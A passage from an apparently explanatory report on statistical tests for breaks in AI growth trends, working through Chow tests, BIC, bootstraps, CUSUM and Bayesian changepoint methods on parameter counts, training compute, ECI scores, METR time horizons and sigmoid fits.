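| Leave out Llama 3.1 405B | 0.63 | 54 | 9.6 |
| Add Kimi K3 | 0.15 | 24 | 5.8 |
| Put GPT-4 at 520 billion | 0.03 | 78 | 6.9 |

F is above the critical value every time, so the finding of a break is fairly robust to these changes. The slope after the break, which a forecaster would extrapolate, is very sensitive to them. Adding or removing one Meta model moves it between 0.05 OOM a year (parameter counts double about every six years) and 0.63 OOM a year (they double about every six months).

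Hand-picking also makes F larger by reducing scatter. People remember these models because each was among the largest of its time, so they lie close to a line. The broad group of small systems in the 2022 parameter study had scatter of about 1 OOM, compared with about 0.3 OOM here. With 1 OOM of scatter, the same improvement in fit would give an F of about 1.7, and the forecaster would report no break.

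GPT-3 is also a poor place to split the data, because a split just after an unusually high point makes the line before it steeper and the line after it flatter.

Epoch AI had the same difficulty with training compute. A line fitted to only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave growth of 10.9 times a year, with an interval from 4.0 to 62.6. Epoch AI preferred the estimate from all of OpenAI's top models, which was 5.3 times a year.

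### Searching for the date

The critical value of 6.9 is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without seeing the data. Here the date came from the data, since anyone who has looked at the chart knows that the steep climb ends with GPT-3. Economists debated the same problem with the 1973 oil shock. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses*, pointed out that a break around that date is appealing because people already know that slower growth followed. They concluded that tests should treat the date as unknown.

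*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) measured how much this matters. Christiano tested 158 quarters of American output after the Second World War for a change in the height and slope of the trend. By the standard table, an F above 3.1 is significant at the 5% level, and the F statistic exceeded that value at dates in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 and 1981. Christiano then generated 1,000 artificial histories with no break and ran the same test on each.

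The correct critical value was 5.5 for a date fixed in advance in the middle of the period, because the standard table is inaccurate for a series in which each quarter depends on earlier ones. It was 10.2 for an investigator who picks the date with the largest F. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, and more than 40% of the artificial histories produced one at least that large. An investigator who used the ordinary method would have found a break in almost all of the artificial histories.

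The usual remedy is to include the search for the break date in the test. In 1960, Richard Quandt proposed computing the statistic at every candidate date and keeping the largest. Each additional date makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the largest needs a higher critical value than a statistic computed at a single date. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) provided the first general way to calculate that value.

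According to Zivot, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to 8.85 when one coefficient may change and the search covers the middle 70% of the data. The 8.85 figure is for variables that do not trend. On a growth chart the variable is time, which does trend, so the forecaster needs different critical values and usually has to simulate them, as Christiano did.

With only eight models, there is a simpler way to correct for choosing the break date. Each line needs at least three models to have any scatter around it, which leaves three possible places for the break. F is 16.0 for a break after T5, 16.8 after GPT-3 and 3.2 after Gopher. The chance that at least one of three tests gives a false alarm is at most three times the chance for one, so the 1.1% becomes at most 3.4%. That is still below 5%, but it corrects only for choosing among three dates, and no calculation corrects for choosing the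 eight models.

Fixing the date in advance also has a drawback, because a significant result at that date may come from a change at some other date. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) makes this point. In a simulation by Zivot, the relation between two variables changed halfway through 200 observations. The Chow test gave F = 374 at the true date, but it also gave 11 at the one-quarter mark and 18 at the three-quarter mark, both highly significant. A forecaster who tests only March 2022, the month of the Chinchilla paper, and finds a significant break has therefore not shown that the break happened that month.

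The search must also skip both ends of the data, where one of the lines would be fitted to too few points. Andrews recommended leaving out 15% at each end. For a series spaced evenly from mid-2018 to late 2026, this means the search can't find a break in the last 15 months, the period forecasters most want to know about.

### Bend or jump

Two separate lines need not meet at the break. The general description of a trend that changes at date T is

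log₁₀(size) = a + b × t + d × D + c × D × (t − T) + noise

where D is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. The coefficient d is the size of the jump and c is the change in slope. A pure level shift has c = 0. A pure bend has d = 0, and the chart then shows one continuous line with a kink in it.

For the eight flagship models, d is not needed. The line through the first four and the line through the last four, when extended, meet in late summer 2020, in the 19-month gap between GPT-3 (May 2020) and Gopher (December 2021). A kinked line with its corner there fits exactly as well as two separate lines and uses one fewer coefficient. But the corner's position is a product of the gap, since the list has no flagship in that period and the path could have had almost any shape.

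The distinction matters more when the two descriptions fit about equally well but give different growth rates, as they do for training compute.

### The Bayesian information criterion

F compares two descriptions at a time. A forecaster with several candidates, such as one line, a bend, and a bend with a jump, can instead score each with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(R / n) + p × ln(n)

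R is the residual sum of squares and p is the number of quantities the forecaster estimated from the data. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with each extra quantity, so a lower score is better. Only differences between scores for the same data are meaningful. On the scale Lohn uses, a difference below 2 is insignificant, 2 to 5 is weak evidence and 5 to 10 is strong evidence.

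The break date is one of the estimated quantities, but it is an unusual one, because the search for it gives chance so many opportunities. Statisticians have worked out that it should cost about as much as three ordinary coefficients, according to Boldea and Hall, who find it surprising that so few applied researchers use the heavier penalty. For the eight flagship models the scores are:

| Description | BIC, date counted once | BIC, date counted three times |
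|---|---|---|
| One line | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Bend | −15.8 | −11.6 |
| Bend and jump | −13.7 | −9.5 |

The model with a bend scores better than the single line under either penalty, though the heavier penalty cuts its lead by almost a third. Eight data points are too few for BIC, whose justification assumes a large sample.

### The bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces a table of critical values with simulation, and Boldea and Hall recommend it even where a table exists. In their recipe, the forecaster:

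1. fits one line to all the data, as if there were no break, and records each model's distance from it;
2. multiplies each distance by a random number, for example +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, and adds the results back to the line, which gives an artificial series with no break and about the same scatter;
3. finds the largest F in the artificial series, searching the same dates as in the real one;
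4. repeats this 400 or 1,000 times and counts how often the artificial series produce an F above the real one.

Each model keeps its own amount of scatter, so the method still works when later models are more scattered than earlier ones. It assumes that the errors are independent, and nobody has yet proved that a bootstrap works for this test when they are correlated. Boldea and Hall expect that reshuffling blocks of neighbouring errors would work.

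Epoch AI's bootstrap refits the trend to random resamples of the real data. This gives ranges for the growth rate and the break date, and a count of how often each description of the trend is preferred, but it does not give a critical value.

### Several breaks

The trend in parameter counts may have broken twice, with a bend in 2020 and a drop in 2023. A test for one break can miss two breaks like these, especially if growth later returns to its earlier rate, because any single split leaves data from different trends mixed together on at least one side.

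Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard method in 1998. The investigator first tests the hypothesis of no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. If that test finds a break, further tests compare one break with two, then two with three, until an extra break no longer improves the fit enough. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each test when the maximum is five, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the sequence at 5% or less.

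Trying every combination of dates would take too long, because there are more than 70 million ways to place five breaks in a series of 100 points. But the series has only 5,050 possible segments, one for each pair of start and end points. The computer fits a line to each segment once and then finds the best sequence of segments.

Casini and Perron advise against following the sequence mechanically because it often stops too early, for example when two breaks cancel out and neither looks significant on its own. Once the first test has shown that there is some break, they would start the sequence at one or more breaks instead of zero. They also report that finding the biggest break first, holding it fixed and looking for the next is safe in many kinds of data but fails for breaks in a straight-line trend. A forecaster with a growth chart therefore has to estimate all the break dates together.

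AI series are usually too short for this kind of test. If each segment must contain at least 15% of the data, a segment of the eight flagship models could have only two points, and a line can be fitted perfectly to any two points. Even a frontier series of 50 models would have only about eight per segment if it had five breaks.

### Breaks in training compute

Epoch AI's 2024 study of training compute from 2010 to May 2024 is the most thorough published break analysis of an AI trend. Epoch used 333 compute estimates for notable models, three times as many as in its 2022 study. It fitted four curves to each series: a single exponential, an exponential with a bend, an exponential with a bend and a jump, and a hyperbolic curve, on which growth speeds up continuously. For the two curves with a bend, it chose the break date with the lowest BIC and required at least ten models on each side. It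 then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

The hyperbolic curve never won, so the table leaves it out. BIC scores can be compared only within a row.

| Series | BIC, one line | BIC, bend | BIC, bend and jump | Date of bend | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1352 | 1358 | 1361 | December 2018 | November 2013 to October 2023 |
| Running top ten | 239 | 201 | 195 | January 2018 | December 2016 to January 2018 |
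| Running top ten without AlphaGo | 222 | 202 | 203 | January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 |
| All notable language models | 683 | 693 | 695 | September 2019 | June 2018 to November 2023 |
| Running top ten language models | 151 | 136 | 136 | June 2020 | April 2019 to December 2021 |

For all notable models, a single trend line with growth of 4.1 times a year had the best score. A line with a bend scored 6 points worse, but it had the best score in 42% of the bootstrap samples, and the bend's date could lie almost anywhere in the fourteen years of data. An ordinary chi-squared test of the same bend gave a p-value of about 0.01, which would normally count as significant, but the test does not correct for a search over dates. Epoch AI kept the single line and said it could not rule out an acceleration.

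The running top ten shows a clear break. Both descriptions with a break beat the single line in every bootstrap sample. The result did not depend on the choice of ten, since a bend with a jump won in every sample for each cutoff from 5 to 20. The bend in the top ten is a slowdown, whereas the weak bend in the broad data, at almost the same date, is an acceleration, so a claim that compute growth "changed in 2018" could refer to either.

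The size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that Epoch AI left out of its preferred fit. Both used enormous compute for their time and came out shortly before the break, so including them raises the earlier line and makes the later one look flatter. Growth after the bend was 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times a year without them, with an interval from 3.6 to 4.9. Leaving them out also reduced the bent fit's BIC advantage over a single line from 38 points to 21. Over five years, the difference between the two growth rates is a factor of about three in compute.

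Compute growth slowed later for language models. Their compute started low and grew about tenfold a year until they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, around the time of GPT-3. In the running top ten, the bend came in June 2020, and compute then grew 5.0 times a year. A fit with a jump scored almost the same but gave 6.7 times a year. The data don't show which rate is right, and after five years the two would lead to compute levels that differ by a factor of four. As in the first row, the full set of notable language models shows no convincing break.

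For the top models from Google and DeepMind, BIC favoured a break in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI also ran a cross-validation, in which it fitted each description to nine tenths of the models and used it to predict the rest. The single line predicted slightly better than either broken one, and Epoch AI kept it despite the BIC result. Cross-validation is a useful check on BIC because it penalises a description for predicting badly instead of for having many coefficients.

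The appendix labels its intervals as 80% in the text but 90% in the column headings. The article's main text gives October 2016 to August 2019 as the 80% interval for the 2018 bend, and the appendix lists the same dates under a 90% heading. The growth rate of language models after 2020, 3.1 to 7.3 times a year, also appears once as a 90% interval and once as an 80% one. If the intervals are actually 80%, the 90% intervals would be roughly 1.3 times as wide.

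Lohn had found a slowdown a few months earlier, using an older version of the same data and a different selection rule, which kept every model that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line fit better than a straight one by 32 BIC points, far beyond the threshold for strong evidence. By the Akaike information criterion, a related score, the odds against the straight line were fifty million to one. The brief does not give a date for the kink, although CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* describes steep growth through most of the 2010s and slower growth since.

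The two studies agree that the frontier slowed, but they used largely the same models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The odds of fifty million to one compare only two descriptions and assume independent errors. Epoch AI considers the 10% rule more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten rule.

### How to read a result

A significant break means that a line that changes fits the data better than one straight line, but the change may have been gradual. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, notes that the largest-F test also rejects the hypothesis of no change when a relation drifts slowly. In another of Zivot's simulations, the relation drifted randomly throughout the sample. The test returned an F of 113 and placed the break at observation 77, where nothing in particular had happened.

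A significant slowdown does not imply that growth is about to stop. Lohn read the kink in compute as an early sign that diminishing returns were reducing the drive for larger models, but compute has kept growing at the slower rate for years, still by a factor of four or five a year.

A test often finds no significant break because there is too little data. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI found that compute was growing by a factor of 4.4 a year, in line with the long-run trend, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. If growth had halved or doubled, the test would probably not have detected it. Forecasters should then report the range of growth rates that the data allow, because "no significant break" on its own can be mistaken for evidence of stability.

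Break dates need confidence intervals even more than growth rates do, because people use the dates to argue about causes. But these intervals can be too narrow. Casini and Perron report that when the change in slope is small, the usual method's intervals contain the true date less often than their stated confidence level implies, and some of the more reliable methods can produce an interval as long as the whole series.

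The interval for the June 2020 bend in language model compute runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Both Kaplan's scaling laws and GPT-3 fall within it, so we can't tell from the date which of them mattered, if either did. The interval ends three months before the Chinchilla paper, which seems to rule that paper out as the cause. But if this is an 80% interval, a 90% interval would probably extend to spring 2022 and include the paper.

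## Watching new data for a break as it happens

A break test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the forecaster runs it once. Someone who follows a trend runs it again after every new model, and each run is another chance to mistake ordinary scatter for a bend. Ten independent runs would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The real figure is lower because each run reuses the earlier data. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the false alarm rate for a simple case, where an investigator tests after every observation whether an average differs from zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% within 5 tests, 19% within 10 and 25% within 20, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

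### The forecast check

One remedy is to stop refitting the line. The forecaster fits it to the old models only, forecasts the next one, and measures the miss in standard errors. The standard error of a forecast is

SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the scatter around the line, n is the number of old models, t is the date of the new model, and t̄ is the average date of the old ones. The sum runs over the old models. The 1 under the root accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast is.

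Gopher, released in December 2021, is a good test case. The line fitted to GPT-1, GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3 rises 1.62 OOM a year with scatter of 0.14 OOM, and by December 2021 it reaches 10^13.7 parameters, or about 50 trillion. Gopher had 280 billion, or 10^11.4, which is 2.3 OOM below the line. The standard error of the prediction is 0.14 × √(1 + 0.25 + 3.08) = 0.29, so the miss is 7.8 standard errors. Four models minus two fitted coefficients leave two degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% critical value from the usual 2 to 4.3. The miss is still well above that, so the forecaster would have reported a break.

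Epoch AI dates Gopher to 8 December 2021 and Chinchilla to 29 March 2022, so the alarm would have come nearly four months before the Chinchilla paper, which people usually credit with the change.

The size of the miss depends on details that seem harmless:

| Description of ordinary growth | Forecast for December 2021 | Standard error, OOM | Miss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line, models dated by month | 10^13.7 | 0.29 | 7.8 |
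| Fixed line, models dated by day | 10^13.6 | 0.28 | 7.4 |
| Random walk with drift | 10^13.9 | 0.51 | 4.7 |

The alarm survives in every row, but only just under the random walk.

The check worked because growth had almost stopped. Four points are too few to detect a much milder slowdown. The 95% range for the fixed line's forecast runs from about 3 trillion to 890 trillion parameters. If growth had halved after GPT-3, Gopher would have had about 3.3 trillion parameters, which is within that range, and the forecaster would have seen nothing wrong.

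It also worked because it was a single check. A forecaster who planned ten checks and wanted to keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% would have to run each at the 0.5% level. With two degrees of freedom, that raises the critical value to 14.1, and the check would not have flagged Gopher.

The alarm did not go off until December 2021 because the next flagship on the list, Gopher, did not come out until then. Any new flagship no larger than GPT-3 would have set it off from January 2021 onwards. One miss is not enough to distinguish a bend from a level shift or a single small model.

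### Adding up small misses

The forecast check ignores a run of small misses in the same direction. The British statistician E. S. Page solved this for factory inspection in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), with a running total called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each model, the forecaster updates the total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + shortfall − allowance)

The shortfall is how far the model fell below the old line, in standard deviations of the scatter. The allowance, often 0.5, keeps ordinary scatter from piling up. The floor at zero keeps a run of unusually large models years ago from hiding a run of small ones now. The forecaster reports a break when the total passes a threshold, often 4. To watch for faster growth, the forecaster keeps a second total for models above the line. With these settings and independent scatter, the two totals together give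 a false alarm about once in 168 models, or once in 28 years for a frontier series with six models a year.

Suppose such a series has scatter of 0.3 OOM, and growth slows by 0.16 OOM a year, from 5x a year to about 3.5x. Limits on compute could cause a modest slowdown like this. The first model after the bend falls 0.027 OOM short of the old line, the next 0.053, and so on. Ignoring scatter, the first five shortfalls add nothing to the total because they are smaller than the allowance, and the total passes 4 at the fifteenth model, two and a half years after the bend.

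Page's scheme still gives a false alarm sooner or later. Chu, Stinchcombe and White, in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996), wanted one that an economist could run forever with a fixed chance of ever being wrong. They start with a training period of n observations that the investigator is willing to assume contains no break. The investigator then adds up the standardised misses, with no allowance and no floor, and reports a break if the sum after k new observations is further from zero than

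√((n + k) × (a² + ln((n + k) / n)))

With a² = 5.99, a series without a break has a 5% chance of ever crossing this boundary, because the boundary widens fast enough to allow for the sum's random drift.

The guarantee delays detection. With 30 models of training data and the old line treated as known, the same slowdown crosses the boundary at about the twentieth model, after 3.3 years. The guarantee is also approximate and becomes more accurate with a longer training period, so it means little for a series of four models.

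Both schemes assume that misses are independent, so under a random walk a single lasting shock can trigger them. A forecaster who thinks a random walk is plausible should instead add up the surprises in growth from one model to the next.

### Keeping a probability for every possible break date

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) replaces the alarm threshold with a running probability for each possible age of the current trend, counted in models. An age of four means that the current trend includes only the last four models. An age of zero means that the next model will start a new trend.

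When a new model comes out, the forecaster takes each possible age in turn and multiplies its probability by how likely a trend of that age made the new model's size. Most of the result goes to the possibility that the trend continues and is now one model older. A small share, H, goes to the possibility that the trend has just ended. In symbols, for a new value x:

P(age is now r + 1) ∝ P(age was r) × πᵣ(x) × (1 − H)

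P(age is now 0) ∝ Σᵣ P(age was r) × πᵣ(x) × H

πᵣ(x) is the probability density of x under a trend fitted to the previous r models, and the sum runs over all ages. The forecaster then divides each value by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. H is the assumed chance of a break after any one model, so H = 0.1 means a break every ten models on average.

Before seeing Gopher, a forecaster who uses H = 0.1 and is sure that the first four models share a trend puts a 90% chance on that trend continuing and a 10% chance on a new one starting. The old trend gave Gopher's size a density of 0.007 per OOM. The new trend has no data yet, so the forecaster has to guess which sizes it would produce. If every size between GPT-3's and the old trend's forecast is equally likely, the density is 0.41 per OOM. Multiplying each density by its prior gives 0.9 × 0.007 = 0.006 for the old trend and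 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.041 for the new one, so the probability of a new trend is 0.041 / (0.006 + 0.041) = 87%.

With H = 0.02, the same data give 55%. Four models are too few to estimate the scatter well, so even a miss of 7.8 standard errors doesn't overwhelm the prior, and two reasonable people could disagree about whether the trend broke at Gopher. The advantage of the method is that H is written down, so they could see that they disagree because they chose different values of it.

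### How long a bend takes to show

Whatever the method, noise sets a lower limit on the detection delay. The standard error of a fitted slope is s divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For m models released d years apart, that sum is d² × m(m² − 1)/12, or roughly d²m³/12. The standard error of the new slope is therefore

SE ≈ s × √12 / (d × m^1.5)

Suppose the forecaster reports a bend when the slope has changed by z standard errors. Setting z × SE equal to the true change in slope, Δ, and solving for the time m × d gives the delay in years:

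delay ≈ (z × s × √12 / Δ)^(2/3) × d^(1/3)

In the example above, s is 0.3 OOM, d is one sixth of a year and Δ is 0.16 OOM a year. For Δ to reach two standard errors, m^1.5 has to reach 78, so m is about 18 and the delay is three years. By then the old trend line is too high by a factor of three.

The delay is shorter if the forecaster knows the trend's level at the break, for example because there was no jump and the new line must start where the old one ended. The forecaster can then measure distances from the break instead of from the middle of the new data. The sum of squared distances becomes roughly d²m³/3, which halves the standard error and cuts the delay to about two years.

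| Scatter, OOM | Slowdown, OOM a year | Models a year | Delay in years, level unknown | Delay in years, level known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 6 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Doubling the number of models shortens the wait to detect a break by only a fifth, while halving the scatter shortens it by more than a third.

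These delays are somewhat optimistic. When the true change in slope is two standard errors, the forecaster has only an even chance of detecting it, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. An 80% chance requires 2.8 standard errors, which lengthens a three-year delay to nearly four years. The formula also treats the old slope as known and the errors as independent.

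### A simulated acceleration

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a monitoring method by simulation. The paper introduced the statistical framework behind the ECI, in which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

The researchers simulated data with a known acceleration. In their example, model capability rises along a straight line until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the original pace. The simulation covers 600 models over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks. The researchers then estimated every model's capability from the scores alone, fitted a kinked line to the frontier models without fixing the break date in advance, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the new slope to the old one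 exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise, they detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Raising the noise eightfold, from half the baseline to four times the baseline, made the delay 4.1 times as long on average. The delay formula predicts a factor of 4, since the delay scales with noise to the power 2/3. They detected an acceleration 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised them.

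The simulation gave two to three months, rather than three years, under favorable conditions, with 60 models a year and very little scatter. The formula also gives about three months with those settings. The real ECI had 17 record-setting models in four years, about one every three months, so a forecaster who followed it for two or three months would usually have one new point.

The method also gave many false alarms. It found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one history in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc, recommend using it only to flag cases for further study, and suggest that proper sequential tests might do better.

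### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on real scores. The frontier had improved by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was below their threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. A forecaster using such a rule misses around half of all true doublings no matter how much data comes in, because the estimated ratio is about as likely to land just below 2 as just above it.

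Other analyses agree that capabilities sped up during 2024 but not on when:

| Series | Break | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores of Ho and colleagues | March or April 2024 | 1.95 times |
| ECI, Epoch AI's fit | 8 April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| METR time horizon, METR's original analysis | 2024 | 1.75 times |
| METR time horizon, Epoch AI's fit | October 2024 | 1.4 times |

The paper by Ho and colleagues puts the break in April in the text and in March in a figure caption. Another fit to METR's series, using only record-setting models, puts it in February or March, so the same data can yield dates eight months apart.

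Epoch AI, which published the most detail, fitted a kinked line to the 17 record-setting models between December 2021 and December 2025 and found that growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year at the break. Refitting the line to random resamples gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

The statistical evidence for a break was weaker than the headline implied. The kinked line had a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a straight line (lower is better). A lead of 3.4 is weak evidence on the scale Lohn uses, though the kinked line also beat the straight line in about 80% of the resamples. If the break date counts as three coefficients, as the stricter theory recommends, the kinked line's BIC rises to 52.7 and the straight line wins.

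Epoch AI's scores can also be read as showing a stall that ended in 2024. The record rose by 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4 in March 2023, or 17 a year. It rose by barely 1.5 points over the next 13 months, then by about 17 a year until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On this reading, the "before" slope of 8.3 averages a fast period with a flat one. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain (the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110), so they could overstate the early climb. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the older models doesn't change its conclusions much.

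The forecast check would have missed this acceleration. A line through the seven record-setters up to April 2024 has scatter of nearly 5 points, mostly because of those early models. Gemini 3 Pro, 19 months later, beat the line's forecast by 11.5 points, which is only 1.5 standard errors, short of the critical value of 2.6. Gopher was easier to catch because parameter counts had followed a tight line and then nearly stopped growing, whereas here the earlier trend was noisier and the growth rate less than doubled.

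The faster pace has lasted, which is the best evidence that it was real. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI split the frontier by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, raised the record by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. Non-reasoning models raised it by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

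Reasoning models, the obvious explanation for the break in the ECI, seem to have come too late to cause it. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the break and outside its 90% interval.

The method probably explains part of the mismatch. Epoch AI's reasoning line starts in September 2024, about 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. If the reasoning line were extended backwards, the two would meet in early February 2024. A kinked line can't jump, so it can fit a jump followed by faster growth only by bending too early. A break in September 2024 that combined a jump with a bend could therefore show up in a kinked fit as a bend in spring.

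But reasoning models don't seem to be the whole explanation, because progress in non-reasoning models sped up too. In the same table, the best non-reasoning score rose 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, and 11 points over the following year. One possible cause is heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Epoch AI mentions it alongside reasoning models. Another is GPT-4's long lead, since any series of record scores looks flat until rivals catch up. The break date is too uncertain to distinguish between these explanations.

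These reports also came late. In March 2025, METR's paper noted a possible acceleration, about a year after the earliest estimated date for it. Epoch AI fitted its kinked line to data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break it found. That is a little longer than the 10 to 16 months the formula suggests for four records a year and a change in slope of 7 points a year, using the scatter of about 3 points around the ECI trend that the fit implies.

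Even a perfect statistical method would detect a break only after the change at the AI companies that caused it. METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because an outsider can observe it only once a model has the capability. Whatever changed at the companies in 2024 happened before they released the models that showed it.

### Eight months of agent spending

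Data from inside a company can arrive sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how much the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

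Emberson fitted trend lines with breakpoints to this series in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists the analysis under 5 October, less than two months after the mid-August figures.

The delay can be this short because the growth is so steep. Doubling every month is 3.6 OOM a year, five times the recent pace of training compute, and a change that large stands out from noise within a few months. But the series contains few separate episodes. Willison (2026) describes the chart of median spending as close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June, flat into July and about $600 by late August. The daily figures add little independent information because neighbouring days are nearly identical. A monthly doubling time estimated from the latest stretch rests largely on one surge after one plateau, and OpenAI calls its measurements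 preliminary.

The rate can't last, because at one doubling a month the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of computing a day by August 2027.

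## Fitting a curve that levels off

Break tests can show that growth has slowed but not that it is about to stop. Forecasters who expect a stop usually fit a logistic curve, or sigmoid, which starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The fitted curve gives estimates of the ceiling's height and the date when growth is fastest. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted one to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and concluded that growth was already past its fastest point. That conclusion can now be checked against later measurements.

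### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic formula has three quantities to estimate:

size = C / (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

C is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the midpoint, the date when the size reaches half of C. The midpoint is also the inflection point, after which the absolute gain per year starts to shrink.

Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately C × e^(−k × t₀) × e^(k × t), an ordinary exponential. C and t₀ affect it only through one combined number, C × e^(−k × t₀), which sets the height of the line on a logarithmic chart. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same number, so the two curves are nearly indistinguishable in early data.

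The curve then falls gradually below the exponential, by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, or 0.05 OOM. At the midpoint it is 50% below, or 0.3 OOM. Its slope on a logarithmic chart falls by the same percentage, so it has halved by the midpoint.

With a scatter of 0.2 OOM, even a forecaster who knew the exponential exactly would need about 76 models at a tenth of the ceiling before their average shortfall from the exponential reached two standard errors. At the midpoint, two models would be enough, but by then the slowdown has already happened.

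The table shows two curves with the same early growth, doubling every four months, but one has a ceiling ten times higher than the other. The quantity could be a time horizon in hours.

| Date | Pure exponential | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| In one year | 80 | 44 | 74 |
| In two years | 640 | 86 | 390 |
| In three years | 5,120 | 98 | 837 |

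Today the two curves differ by 9%, or 0.04 orders of magnitude, but in three years they will differ by a factor of more than eight. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the data so far could get either ceiling, depending on whether the last one or two models came out slightly high or low.

The midpoint is less sensitive than the ceiling. It shifts only by as long as the exponential takes to grow tenfold, from about 13 months away in the first case to 27 in the second. So a forecaster with a rough estimate of the ceiling from another source can still get a useful date for the midpoint.

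### Raw values or logarithms

A curve-fitting program picks the curve with the smallest total squared error, so the result depends on how error is measured. In METR's series, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 137 minutes. If a curve gives 10 minutes for GPT-4 and 123 for GPT-5, the error in minutes is larger for GPT-5 (14 versus about 6), but the proportional error is larger for GPT-4 (two and a half times too high versus 10% too low).

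In raw minutes, the GPT-4 miss adds 36 to the total and the GPT-5 miss adds 196. In logarithms, the GPT-4 miss counts about seventy times as much as the GPT-5 miss. A fit to raw values will therefore match the latest models closely even if that means large relative errors on the early ones. A fit to logarithms gives a 2019 model the same weight as a 2025 model, even if the forecaster cares only about the recent trend.

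Whether to fit the raw time horizons or their logarithms depends on the noise. Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, because a mistake in timing the tasks shifts it by a percentage, and this favours logarithms. A curve fitted to the raw values can level off only because the newest model falls short of the trend by an ordinary amount, since a miss of 20% is 27 minutes for GPT-5 but less than one minute for GPT-4.

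### The sigmoid through METR's data

METR already uses a logistic curve for a different purpose, which is to estimate each model's time horizon from its success rate on tasks of different lengths. In the notation of a research note by METR (2026), a model with a 50% time horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR warns in another note that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, because the same β applies to the whole curve.

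The dispute is about the next step, the trend in h over time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, which gave the seven-month doubling time. According to Ge and colleagues, that paper's appendix also discussed a sigmoid and put the inflection point far in the future. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that METR did not use a sigmoid because growth had shown no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when only the left side of an S-curve is available.

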